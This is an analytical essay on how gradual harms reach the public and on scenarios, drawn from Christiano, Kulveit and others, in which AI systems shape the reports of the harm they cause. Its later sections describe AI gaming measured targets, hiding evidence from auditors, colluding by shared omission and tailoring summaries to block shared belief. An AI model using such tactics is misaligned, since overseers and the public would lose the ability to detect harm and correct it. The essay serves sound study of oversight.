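# When AI Systems Control the Reports of the Harm They Cause

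## How slow harm becomes public knowledge, and two ways this can fail

Democratic feedback is the process by which people find out that a policy, company or institution is harming them and force it to change. It works through elections, newspapers, courts, complaints and protest, all of which depend on information. Voters, for example, cannot punish a failure they have never heard of. When a factory explodes, people in the town know about it without a report. Gradual harms, such as polluted groundwater or chronic malnutrition, build up over years, and most people learn of them only from reports. Who writes those reports has long mattered in politics, and the question takes a new form when an AI system that causes a gradual harm also writes, filters or summarizes the information people get about it.

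### Sen's argument

The best-known argument that public knowledge protects against disaster comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Critics dispute how much a free press can do on its own. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003), for example, discusses the Bihar famine of 1966–67. Sen's reasoning can be sound even if the rule has exceptions.

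One reason is that democracy gives rulers an incentive to stop famines by making them bear part of the penalty. Kings, presidents and generals do not starve in a famine, as Sen (1996) points out in *Freedom Favors Development*, and where there are no elections, opposition or open criticism, they face no penalty for failing to stop one. The victims' votes alone would not be enough to change this, because a famine rarely affects more than 5 percent of a population and at most 10 percent. A government has to fear the anger of people who are in no danger of starving, and those people are angry because they have read or heard about the famine.

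The other reason is that governments need information too. Crop failure and lost work show first in the villages, and journalists and opposition politicians have a motive to go and look, especially when the facts embarrass the people in office. Sen regards a free press and an active opposition as the best early warning system a country threatened by famine can have. Without them, rulers can fool themselves. During China's famine of 1958–1961, local officials sent up inflated harvest reports, and Sen wrote that the lack of free news "even misled the government itself".

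The information role and the incentive role can fail separately. In 1962, Mao Zedong conceded to a gathering of party cadres that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below. As Sen notes, he did not mention anything that would have penalized the leadership for ignoring that information. Bengal had the opposite problem in 1943, when the governor knew about the famine but had no election to lose. British India's Famine Codes, rules from the 1880s, obliged officials to organize relief once they declared a famine. *Food and Freedom* (Sen, 1987) describes an internal letter in which the governor explained that the government had not declared one because it wanted to avoid this obligation.

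### The chain from harm to remedy

Between a harm and its remedy lie several steps, and each can break by itself.

| Link | What has to happen | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Something does damage | The damage is too faint or too remote for anyone to notice |
| Record | Someone measures it or writes it down | Nobody measures, or the instrument misses it |
| Compiled figure | Someone turns many records into a total, a rate or a trend | The records stay in separate files, or the total tracks the wrong thing |
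| Publication | The figure reaches people outside the office that compiled it | The office keeps it, or no outlet has the staff to print it |
| Belief | Readers take the figure to be true | Readers distrust the source, or a rival figure reassures them |
| Shared belief | Readers know that others believe it too | Each reader takes the worry for a private one |
| Pressure | People complain, vote, sue or protest | They have no vote, no court, and nothing the responsible party needs |
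| Response | The responsible party repairs the damage | It lacks the means, or it waits for the pressure to pass |

A figure can mislead even when nobody lies. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Dreze and Sen (1989) describe the warning system that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran during the African food crises of 1983–85. It concentrated on the wrong quantity, each country's total food supply. People often starve because their own group, such as landless labourers, has lost the income to buy food, and this can happen while the national total looks adequate. Better figures would not have been enough. Dreze and Sen looked at famines that governments had averted in Botswana, Cape Verde, Kenya, Zimbabwe and India, and found it hard to give formal warning techniques a central part in any of them. They put just as much weight on the spread of information and its use in public pressure.

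Shared belief is the easiest link to overlook. A resident who privately suspects the tap water will buy bottled water. She will go to a council meeting if she expects forty neighbours to be there. Everyone who reads a front-page story knows that the neighbours have seen it too. Forty private letters with the same text don't give readers that knowledge, and neither does a private answer from a doctor or a chatbot.

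When the later links hold, publication can change what the responsible party does. In 1996 US law began to require water suppliers to mail news of their violations to the households they serve. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) cite an earlier estimate, by two of them, that this cut violations in Massachusetts by 30 to 44 percent. The estimate covers only one state, and the Transparency Policy Project presents it alongside a less optimistic 2011 review by the federal Government Accountability Office. Even with a larger sample, a drop in recorded violations could mean that the water got cleaner or that fewer violations were recorded, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

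### Why slow harm needs compiled figures

India's newspapers and opposition parties were very effective against famine after independence, but they did far less about ordinary undernourishment. Starvation deaths make news, while chronic hunger raises the death rate, which Dreze and Sen call "primarily a statistical picture".

They estimated how many people regular deprivation killed in India by comparing its death rate with China's. In the mid-1980s, India's rate was 12 per thousand people a year and China's was 7. Applied to India's 781 million people, the gap of 5 per thousand amounts to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India lost more people to regular deprivation every eight years than China lost in its entire famine. The estimate is rough, since crude death rates also depend on how old a population is.

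In a town of 73,000 people, a death rate of 7 per thousand a year means about 1.4 deaths a day, and a rate of 12 means about 2.4. Each death has its own cause, such as a fever, a difficult birth or a bad winter, so even an honest and observant witness could not point to the extra one. The increase can be seen only by comparing the two rates, and someone has to compile both first.

Sudden disasters are different because they have witnesses, so an official who denies a flood has to contradict everyone who stood in it. Officials can deny a slow rise in mortality without contradicting anyone's experience, because no single day looked like a disaster. People also get used to worsening conditions and judge each year by the one before. Sen accepted that this limits his own argument, since democracies have done best against disasters that are easy to understand.

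So the early steps, the record and the compiled figure, matter much more when harm is slow. Whoever controls them decides whether the later steps have anything to work with.

### Passive decay and the controlled channel

A channel is any route by which news of a harm reaches people who could act on it, such as a newspaper, a statistic, a complaint, a price or a chatbot's answer. The mediator is whoever or whatever writes, filters or summarizes what passes along the channel. An interested mediator gains when a harm it caused goes unreported, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

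Passive decay occurs when elections, the press or protest weaken through neglect, lost funding or lost leverage, but nobody steers the information that still gets through. A channel is controlled if the party causing the harm shapes its content, and independent if that party cannot write, filter or summarize it.

Suppose a town's wells are slowly picking up a chemical. The level is now 6 units and rises by half a unit a year, so it will reach the legal limit of 10 in eight years. Nobody can taste the difference. Any one test can be off by a unit in either direction, which is as much as the level changes in two years, so someone has to compare several years of tests to see the trend.

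Suppose the town's newspaper closes. A county laboratory still tests the water and files correct results at the town hall, but nobody replaces the reporter who used to go through the file every spring. The chain breaks at publication. The earlier steps still work, so a doctor or a retired teacher can repair the break by copying out eight years of results and restarting the chain from there. The residents may know nothing about the water, but they know that their newspaper has closed and that they hear less news than they used to.

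Suppose instead that the newspaper thrives, but the water company, whose old wells are causing the harm, tests the water and writes the yearly report. The paper prints the company's figures, and residents believe them and know that their neighbours do too. Council elections take place on time. Publication, belief and shared belief all work, but they spread the false message that the water is fine. Nobody presses for action, and residents see no sign that anything is missing.

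No one at the company has to lie for this to happen. A technician might rerun every test that comes back above 10, for the sensible reason that instruments misfire, and keep the second reading, but never rerun a low one. If readings can be off by a unit either way, some high readings will be replaced by low ones but never the reverse. The company's record will then make the water look cleaner than it is.

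Money for journalism would solve the problem in the town that lost its newspaper. In the town that relies on the company's figures, it would only pay for a second newspaper to print the same figures. That town lacks an outside record, meaning one kept by someone other than the company, such as a university's own samples or the local hospital's admissions. The two failures can also make each other worse. Once the newspaper has gone, the company's leaflet may be the only account of the water that anyone receives.

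Counting outlets is a poor way to judge how independent their reports are. Dreze and Sen cite a survey of famine warning in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, that listed 39 separate systems. Fourteen collected their own data. The other 25 reused data from other agencies, so several systems could have repeated one agency's mistake and appeared to confirm it.

The company's town has real parallels. American water suppliers prepare their own quality reports for customers, within federal requirements. MassDEP's *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*, a page from the Massachusetts environmental regulator, offers them a template, guidance and a form for certifying that they sent the report. This arrangement may work well enough where someone checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling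 by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares those audits with the true emissions. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust that damages lungs, but the real share was 59 percent. False readings tended to land just under the limit. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit market to reward accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their emissions. The cut in emissions is the more important result for the chain, since it means that an honest record was enough to set off the later links.

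### Fabricating, omitting and framing

How a mediator can distort a report depends on its job. A mediator that generates reports can fabricate, as the Gujarat auditors did when they recorded readings their instruments had not given. An editor who picks letters for publication, or a program that ranks search results, only filters material, and so can omit things but not add them. A mediator that summarizes can also omit things, and it can frame a true figure by choosing the comparison, order and adjectives used to present it.

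In the ninth year, when the well water is at 10.5, the company could fabricate the result and print 7. It could frame the result by printing 10.5 under the heading "Better than most towns our age". Or it could omit the result by publishing a table of forty other substances, all correctly measured and within their limits.

A resident can expose the fabrication by sending a few jars of tap water to another laboratory, which would show that the company had published a false statement. The framing is even easier to expose, because the report includes the real figure and anyone can look up the limit. The table of forty is harder to challenge because a laboratory could confirm every line. It looks exactly like the table a town with clean wells would receive, and only a reader who already suspected the missing substance would think to ask about it. The report should have told readers about that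 substance.

Omission is also the hardest of the three to hold against anyone. Every summary leaves out nearly everything, so a gap proves nothing about motive. The company can say it wanted to save space, and it may believe this. If the evening news skips an explosion, the town notices the same night, but no one notices when a report leaves out a change of half a unit a year. To find the omission, readers need all the material the mediator chose from, including every test, every letter and the unranked results. Unless they know that the company tested for forty-one substances, they have no reason to ask about the one missing from its table.

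## Scenarios in which AI systems manage the evidence of their own harm

Anyone at the water company could have looked up the forty-first substance, but several writers on AI risk describe future societies in which nobody could do the same, because AI systems run the business, measure its effects and write the reports. These arguments and stories contain no observations to check, but a reader can still judge each step, and the writers disagree about which step fails.

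### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, boycotts and strikes, but more because these institutions depend on people. A government needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service, and it can't collect these for long from people it has driven to revolt. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can ignore them more easily.

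AI gradually weakens governments' dependence on their citizens. Firms that hand work to AI systems undercut firms that don't, so wages make up a shrinking share of national income. Tax revenue then comes mainly from AI profits, and a government can neglect its voters without running short of money. Automated forces might never refuse an order, as police and soldiers can, and automated surveillance may let a state break up protests before they grow. Elections still take place, but the winners rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Each of these changes speeds up the others, since companies can spend their new profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

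Nobody has to plan any of this. Companies resist regulation to protect their profits, states fear falling behind one another, and people who are fond of an AI companion want others to accept such relationships. The argument is meant to hold even if every AI system does what its developer wants. Mowshowitz accepts it under that assumption in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), and treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. A version of the argument also appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

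Most of this is passive decay. Citizens of such a country could read accurate news and have no way to make the government act on it. In Sen's terms, the information role survives without the incentive role.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but their reason has much more to do with coordination than noticing. For example, voters who try to protect wages through the state would find that the companies replacing workers already use their profits to influence the state. This explains why an informed public might lose, but not why the public would be uninformed.

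Other parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument come closer to an explanation. GDP could grow quickly while almost none of the growth served human needs, so the figure people watch most closely would look reassuring. People would get much of their news and analysis from AI systems that select and tailor it for them. Officials who wanted to review an automated decision might need another AI system to explain it. This could amount to a controlled channel, but only if the systems that select the news and explain the decisions share the interests of whoever causes the harm. Kulveit and colleagues raise that possibility in their most extreme scenarios but say little about how it would come about.

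They also propose indicators that could detect the process early. These include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Others would track how much popular content people still create and how complex new laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. They don't specify who would collect the data. Only a company knows which of its decisions its software made, so an indicator based on companies' own reports would have the same weakness as the water company's yearly report.

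The indicators also need a baseline. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), the user Davidmanheim objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have, and that writers on the subject rarely define that control. Without a definition, two honest statisticians could disagree about whether people in the same country had lost any control.

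Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, the state gains power over how citizens understand the world. This protection might make the problem worse, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would then also decide what they heard.

### Getting what is measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), describes a failure in which the reports themselves go wrong. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, which suits goals that can be measured quickly. Trial and error can reveal which message gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between easily measured goals and harder ones, so that society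 gets better and better at reaching targets such as fewer reported crimes but falls behind on goals such as less crime.

Suppose a police department trains its software to reduce complaints. The town has 400 burglaries a year, and three in four victims file a complaint, for a total of 300. Better patrols that prevented 40 burglaries would remove 30 complaints. A longer complaint form that made one in ten complainants give up would also remove 30, at almost no cost. Both changes would earn the same score, so training would not favour the patrols. Christiano expects policing of this kind to end with a false sense of security, hidden information about police failures, and suppressed complaints.

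He expects the same of legislation. If lawmakers judge a bill by whether voters think it solves a real problem, solving the problem may at first be the best way to win voters' approval. Eventually it becomes easier to weaken voters' ability to see the problem and to give them increasingly convincing accounts of where the country is heading. He also expects investors who want their profits to do some good to be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money has done good.

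These are controlled channels. The police software fails to prevent burglaries and also shapes the record of them, so it is an interested mediator even though nobody told it to hide anything. It resembles the technician who reran only the high readings, but training can try thousands of shortcuts that would never occur to a technician.

Christiano expects that many people would feel vaguely that something had gone wrong, and that some would vote for reform but aim it badly. Educated people would disagree about whether things were bad, since almost everyone would be getting richer for a while. Looking prosperous would itself be one of the targets the system had learned to hit. Many people would have private doubts, but these would never become the shared belief needed for a remedy. For a time, people could correct each bad measure as they found it. Christiano thinks this work would eventually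 become too complex for them, and they would hand it to systems trained in the same way.

### Sensors and audits that stop keeping up

In 2021 Christiano published a longer story in which people see the problem coming and respond sensibly. He wrote it more to explore how good institutions might fail than to forecast what will happen. In the story, society is more competent, alignment is somewhat harder, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He guessed that the story was at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts.

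In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money and plan defence, and the early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory and its auditors collude to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

People fix these problems. When an audit turns out to be wrong, they train the AI on the corrected figure and add a heavy penalty. They check messages against satellites, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. They keep adding outside records, and for years this works. Fraud is no longer worthwhile, cities stay safe, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

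If a system loses its reward whenever people discover a problem within a year, training favours preventing discovery as well as causing no problems. People can tell which the system is doing while they understand the factories. Later, AI systems design the factories, build the sensors and shape the regulations, and people can find out whether a plant makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system, whose training also rewarded the absence of trouble.

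The systems that people train to look for danger also stop being useful. At first their warnings lead to real repairs, but a system trained to produce alarming findings always produces one. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms people understand, while other auditors always report none. People stop reacting to either. Eventually the methods for detecting problems fail completely, and no report records the failure.

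A satellite can stop being an outside record of a factory even if nobody tampers with it. It is independent while people build it and read its pictures. Once AI systems similar to those running the factory design it, transmit its data and interpret its images, it becomes part of the reporting channel it was launched to check.

### Three routes to an interested mediator

Training made the police software an interested mediator. A system can also become one because its owner tells it not to report harm, or because it has aims of its own.

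| Route | How the distortion starts | What it assumes | What would work against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Trainers reward reports that look good to people | The scorers can't tell a good result from a good-looking report | Scoring against an outside record |
| Owner's instruction | A company or government has its system leave out or soften a harm | The owner controls the answers, and users lack a better source | Disclosure laws, independent channels, staff who speak up |
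| The system's own aims | The system pursues something that exposure would threaten | Training can produce such aims, and tests fail to find them | Finding the aims before release, or records beyond the system's reach |

The training route assumes the least, because it needs no bad owner or scheming AI, only a score that is easier to earn with a misleading report than with a good result. Such distortions might be easy to catch, however. Tom Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), point out that a system interested only in its reward has no reason to hide the evidence once it has the reward, so people could later find the problem and improve their oversight. Christiano's story suggests why this might not last. Trainers who find an old fraud will naturally start punishing frauds discovered late, which gives systems a reason to keep the evidence hidden. Much therefore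 depends on how far ahead a system's training makes it plan.

The owner's route requires no flaw in the technology, since a company that knows how to build truthful AI may decide not to sell it. Davidson doubts the conclusions of Kulveit and colleagues, but he develops this scenario as the strongest case for them. In it, customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side, and states prefer systems that justify what they are already doing. The developer stops providing truthful answers on topics where they make it look bad. If the company won't admit any of this internally, its own managers don't get honest answers either, and no system warns them when disaster approaches. Rulers have cut themselves off from accurate information in a similar way, as the inflated harvest reports in China showed.

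In the second part of his 2019 piece, Christiano argues that a system could manage the evidence of its harm to serve its own aims. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence for itself would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. If trainers then favour systems that seem straightforward, they mostly teach influence-seeking systems to seem straightforward. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He also sees reason for hope, because trainers change systems gradually and may have one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to pretend.

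A system with aims of its own would be the hardest of these mediators to test. While it was weak, it would report accurately on every harm that people could check, so a good record on those harms would be little evidence of its accuracy on the rest. Better scoring fixes a system distorted by training, but it could make this one hide harm more carefully. This scenario also requires the strongest assumptions, and scenarios can't show how often those assumptions hold, which takes experiments and records of real incidents.

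### Would people catch the failure anyway?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of 2019, objects to the first part of Christiano's argument. It argues that people try a new method everywhere and soon notice where it gives silly answers. Its example is George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution under a list of constraints, and used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

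Readers replied that Dantzig could refuse to eat what the computer suggested, whereas Christiano imagines systems that act without waiting for approval and run most of the economy. Dantzig was also lucky that the error was obvious, since the computer had suggested 500 gallons of vinegar. He would not have noticed a diet that looked normal but slowly damaged his kidneys, and if the same program had summarized his blood tests, he would have had no reason to stop following it.

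The critic also saw no sign of the failure in the machine learning that companies had deployed by 2019. That was a fair observation, but AI had a small economic role then, so it is weak evidence about systems that do much more. One reader disputed it even for 2019, citing AI researcher Stuart Russell's claim that social-media algorithms made users more extreme and therefore easier to predict. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had answered that the company changed this some time before.

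The last objection is that there is no clear reason to single out measurement. Machine learning also struggled with scarce data and with cause and effect, and one could write a frightening story about either. A reader answered that he expected better systems to overcome those other weaknesses. Measurement is different because every improved system still needs something to produce the score it trains on.

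### Whether rival systems would expose one another

A system that exposed a competitor's harm could earn a large reward. When readers of the 2021 story asked why no inspector blows the whistle, Christiano agreed with much of this argument. He expects AI systems to compete constantly, as the advertising systems of McDonald's and Burger King would. He also thinks whistleblowing would work wherever people could follow the evidence, since developers would train some systems to explain risks anyway. Whistleblowing fails in the story because the dangerous plans don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view.

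Suppose the town has two water companies. If only one of them has contaminated pipes, the other gains by publishing the test results. If both draw on the same contaminated wells, neither gains by reporting the contamination, because it would expose itself too. AI systems that are all rewarded when no one complains are in a similar position. They could compete fiercely for customers and still all leave out the same fact, without ever agreeing to. Christiano suggests something similar about his story, in which systems that are not on the same team still tend to favour outcomes where people are deluded.

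People also have to be able to believe the accusation. A company has a motive to accuse its competitor whether or not the water is bad, so residents will discount its claims. They could have a laboratory test the water, but if none is independent of both companies, they have only the companies' conflicting claims. Davidson describes an equivalent for AI in which some providers keep selling truthful systems, competitors deny that these are any more truthful, and users take the warnings as attacks on their own status. Competition helps most when an outside record can show who is right, but a town with such a record also depends less on competition.

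### Whether AI would make slow harm easier to see

AI could also repair the early links of the chain. A program could read eight years of well tests in the town hall file and spot the rise within seconds. That might be enough in the town that lost its newspaper, but in the town that relies on the company's figures, the program would only summarize the same skewed file.

Davidson's case against gradual disempowerment relies on truthful advice from AI. He argues that slow harm, unlike a sudden seizure of power, gives people time to study it and respond. If developers solve alignment, leaders will have truthful assistants far more capable than any human adviser to warn them where their choices lead. He doesn't think the market for untruthful AI would be strong enough to prevent this, since systems have to be truthful where users can check them, and that truthfulness may carry over to other topics.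 He also argues that these leaders should be able to coordinate, because only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts part of this. He expects people to notice some of AI systems' biases and keep using them, because for almost everybody they will still be the most trustworthy source. He compares them to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political topics but still the best source for anyone who doesn't know an expert. But a source can deserve that trust on average and still fail on a single subject. For example, a resident who had checked ten lines of the company's table of forty substances would have trusted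 the table more.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit asked whom the truthful assistants would be aligned to. He expects a government's systems to serve the government as an institution, so that the people nominally in charge end up approving whatever the institution produces. He compared this to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which once collected money the king could spend and now collects it in his name. Another reader objected that English kings lost their power visibly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. Davidson wondered why officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals.

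Even if Davidson is right about the officials, his argument applies only to people who can question an honest system and act on its answers. He accepts that everyone else might lose their influence, and considers this more likely than all of humanity losing it. Democratic feedback depends on the public having the answers too. A government whose own assistants reported truthfully on the wells could still give residents a chatbot that didn't mention the chemical.

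## Models of a reporter with a stake in the report

Residents who relied on that chatbot would get their news from a reporter that benefits when they don't complain. Economists have studied such reporters for decades, though theirs were employees, salesmen, newspaper owners and governments. Their mathematical models leave out most of real life, but each rests on a short list of assumptions, and a reader can check which of them still hold when an AI system does the reporting. The assumptions are hardest to defend where one AI system can write the reports for many outlets that look separate, and where it can give every reader a different summary.

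### Employees who agree with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why employees tell their supervisors what the supervisors already think. A firm needs its employees to investigate carefully, but a supervisor often can't measure the quality of their findings, so she judges a report by how well it fits her own impression. This rewards effort, because her impression and a careful employee's report are both probably near the truth. But it also rewards an employee who guesses her impression and moves his report towards it.

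At the water company, a supervisor thinks the chemical is at 6 units. A technician who measures 10 doesn't want to look careless, so he reports 8, halfway between his reading and her opinion. If she knows that he does this, she can work back from 8 to 10. Correcting a report for the reporter's known wish to please or to hide something is called discounting.

She recovers the exact reading only because the technician knew what she thought. If he takes her opinion to be 5 on some days and 7 on others, a report of 8 can come from a reading of 11 or 9. She will guess 10, which is right on average but always one unit too high or too low. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, describe Prendergast's general result in similar terms: a superior who allows for the flattery doesn't make systematically biased decisions, but she loses information. They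 suspect that Mao didn't allow enough for it. If a technician simply repeats his supervisor's opinion, she can tell that his report is worthless but can't work out the level from it.

Firms can weaken the temptation to flatter. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts so that its employees stay honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm can keep incentives too, because under what they call integrity contracts the employee both works hard and reports truthfully. So flattering reports come from particular ways of rewarding people, which an employer can change.

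People who rate an AI system's answers are in the supervisor's position if they can't check the answers and the developer trains the system on their ratings. They will find it harder to discount the system's answers than the supervisor does to discount the technician's reports, because she has watched one technician for years, while each answer a reader gets may depend on what the system has inferred about her from earlier questions. To correct an answer, the reader would need to know what the system has inferred about her beliefs, and her neighbour would need a different correction. Comparing outlets won't help much if the same system supplies them all, because they will all repeat the same guess.

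A reporter can also distort advice while wanting nearly the same thing as the person it advises. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows how good several projects are and shares his client's preferences, except that he gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them all. He tilts his recommendation towards projects that look better to her, even when another would be better for both of them. Such an adviser might steer a town council towards a familiar repair it will readily approve and away from a better one it might reject.

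### When silence counts as bad news

Prendergast's supervisor has nothing to check a report against. The outcome is very different when the audience can verify what the reporter says. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the customer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. He can also be vague, so if the true reading is 10, he can say "below 20" but not "below 8".

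The salesman gains nothing by hiding his bad data if customers know he has data, because they can work out why he is silent. Say a water company's reading is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where lower is better, and residents know that the company has tested. If the company says nothing and residents guess the average, they guess 6. A company with a reading of 2 or 4 is therefore better off publishing. Residents then know that a silent company has 6, 8 or 10, and they guess 8. Now a company with a reading of 6 is better off publishing too, which raises the average for silent companies to 9, so a company with a reading of 8 also publishes. Only a company with a reading of 10 has nothing to gain from publishing, so residents treat silence as a reading of 10.

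Milgrom reaches this result by assuming that communication costs nothing and that the audience can detect any withholding. The audience then adopts what he calls a strategy of extreme scepticism, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a closely related argument in the same year.

The argument weakens quickly once the audience can't tell whether there is anything to withhold. Suppose the same company tests the water in only half of all years, and residents don't know which. If the company is silent, it may have no result, in which case the best guess is still 6, or it may be hiding a reading. Weighing both possibilities, residents expect a level of about 6.9. A company with a reading of 2, 4 or 6 therefore publishes, and a company with a reading of 8 or 10 stays silent. Residents then believe the water is cleaner than it is, even though they have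 discounted for the silence as well as anyone could.

Residents aren't sceptical about the forty-first substance, the one missing from the company's table, because a summary has no blank to show the omission. If the law prescribed a form with a line for every substance, an omission would leave a blank, and residents could apply Milgrom's reasoning to it. Communication also takes up readers' limited time.

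When several newspapers summarize the same file separately, one paper's fuller account exposes the gap in another's. If a single AI system writes all the summaries, they can all have the same gap, and comparing them won't reveal it. If the system writes a different summary for each resident, a resident would have to compare hers with a neighbour's to notice the differences. A chatbot could make hiding harder, because a resident can ask it about one substance after another and treat a refusal as she would a blank line in a report. This works only if she knows what to ask about and the chatbot can't make up an answer.

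### The price of silencing the press

Competition among newspapers makes them more expensive to silence. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how expensive. A politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't see the results of her policies before the election. If she is bad, the newspapers may get proof of it, and they can print only what they can prove. The politician sees what proof they have and privately offers each paper cash or, more subtly, a law that helps its owner's other businesses, in exchange for keeping quiet.

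Suppose the whole audience for a scandal is worth 10 to newspapers, and re-election is worth 90 to the politician involved. Favours are awkward to deliver, so she has to spend 2 for every 1 that reaches a paper. To suppress the story, she must give each paper 10, because a paper that expects the others to stay silent can earn 10 by running the story alone. That costs her 20 per paper. She will pay 80 to silence four papers, but silencing five would cost 100, more than the office is worth to her, so she pays nobody and every paper prints the story. The five papers then split the audience and earn 2 each. If she only had to give each paper what it would earn when they all ran the story, the total would be 20 for any number of papers, and adding papers would not make the story harder to suppress.

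In general, the politician buys the press when the number of outlets is smaller than *r*/(*τa*), where *r* is her gain from staying in office, *a* is the value of the full audience, and *τ* is her cost of getting one unit of benefit to an outlet. State ownership lowers *τ*. Across 88 countries, Besley and Prat find that chief executives had been in office for 12.4 years on average where the state held at least 30 percent of the market among the top five newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and don't read it as causal. A long-serving ruler may well acquire newspapers while in office. They also cite records from Peru showing that Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief paid the media about a hundred times what he paid judges and politicians.

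Voters in this model know that the politician may have bought the press, but they still can't gain by voting out every politician about whom they hear nothing. If they did, she would have no reason to pay for silence, the papers would print what they had, and silence would then be a good sign. So voters who hear nothing from a captured press keep the opinion they started with and re-elect her. Milgrom's customers can draw a harsher conclusion from silence because they know the salesman has data, whereas newspapers have nothing to print about an honest politician. When Besley and Prat let politicians choose how much to steal, they find that a country with no scandals has either a very independent press or a very easily captured one.

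Besley and Prat also let each newspaper decide how much to spend on investigation. If wrongdoing is so obvious that even a badly staffed newspaper can prove it, too many newspapers have the story, and the politician gives up trying to silence them. If it is so hard to detect that only a few well-staffed newspapers find it, the politician can buy their silence cheaply. Slow harm can be of this second kind, as when a contaminated well takes years of measurements to understand.

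How well having many news outlets protects against suppression depends on how many of them could break the story without anyone else's consent. Five newspapers that get their local news from one AI system may count as one outlet, in which case the politician pays 20 to silence them instead of 100. If the company that runs the system is also causing the harm, it can suppress the story without being paid. It loses only the audience it gives up by staying silent, which may be almost none if readers have nowhere else to go. Writing a different summary for each reader reduces that loss further, because the company can drop the story only for the few hundred people likely to act on it and keep everyone else's attention.

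Adding outlets has limits, even when they are independent. Besley and Prat assume that readers want informative news. They note that an additional outlet can make bias worse in models where readers prefer news that confirms their beliefs or reporters have political leanings. Their own model also excludes rumour, personal impressions and anonymous sources, which would require readers to decide whom to believe.

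### Knowing that others know

Besley and Prat's voters can act alone, since each casts a ballot in private. Protesters need others to join them, so each must believe that enough other people also know the truth. A front-page story creates that shared belief, but a private answer from a chatbot doesn't. Suppose a council will give way if 40 of the town's 100 adults protest, and a chatbot privately tells 60 of them the truth. None of the 60 knows who else has asked, and each guesses that about 20 people know, so they all stay home even though 40 would have been enough.

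*Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2007) models a population that can overthrow a regime if enough people act together. People have different beliefs about the regime's strength, and the regime can use propaganda. Edmond assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, so nobody takes the propaganda at face value. Propaganda still makes the regime more likely to survive, because the regime exploits the differences between people's beliefs.

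Discounting the propaganda fails here partly because people don't know how much to subtract. A regime has little reason to pay for propaganda if it is either doomed or secure, so the amount of exaggeration depends on the regime's strength, which is what people are trying to find out. Even someone who judges that strength correctly has to guess what thousands of others have concluded, and whether they expect a crowd to turn out against the regime.

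In Edmond's model, a regime gains from propaganda when people's information is precise enough, even though well-informed people might seem harder to fool. People with precise information rely on it heavily and expect others to have seen nearly the same thing, so a regime that can shift what everyone sees also shifts what everyone expects others to do.

The regime has even more power in *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022), where it can commit in advance to any information policy. The same kind of model describes bank runs and currency speculation, which also succeed only if enough people join in. An AI system that writes to each resident separately comes much closer to the regime's freedom in this model than a government with one national newspaper, which had to print roughly the same thing for everybody. The AI system could tell worried residents that few people have raised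 the issue, which would be true as long as the worried residents all kept quiet.

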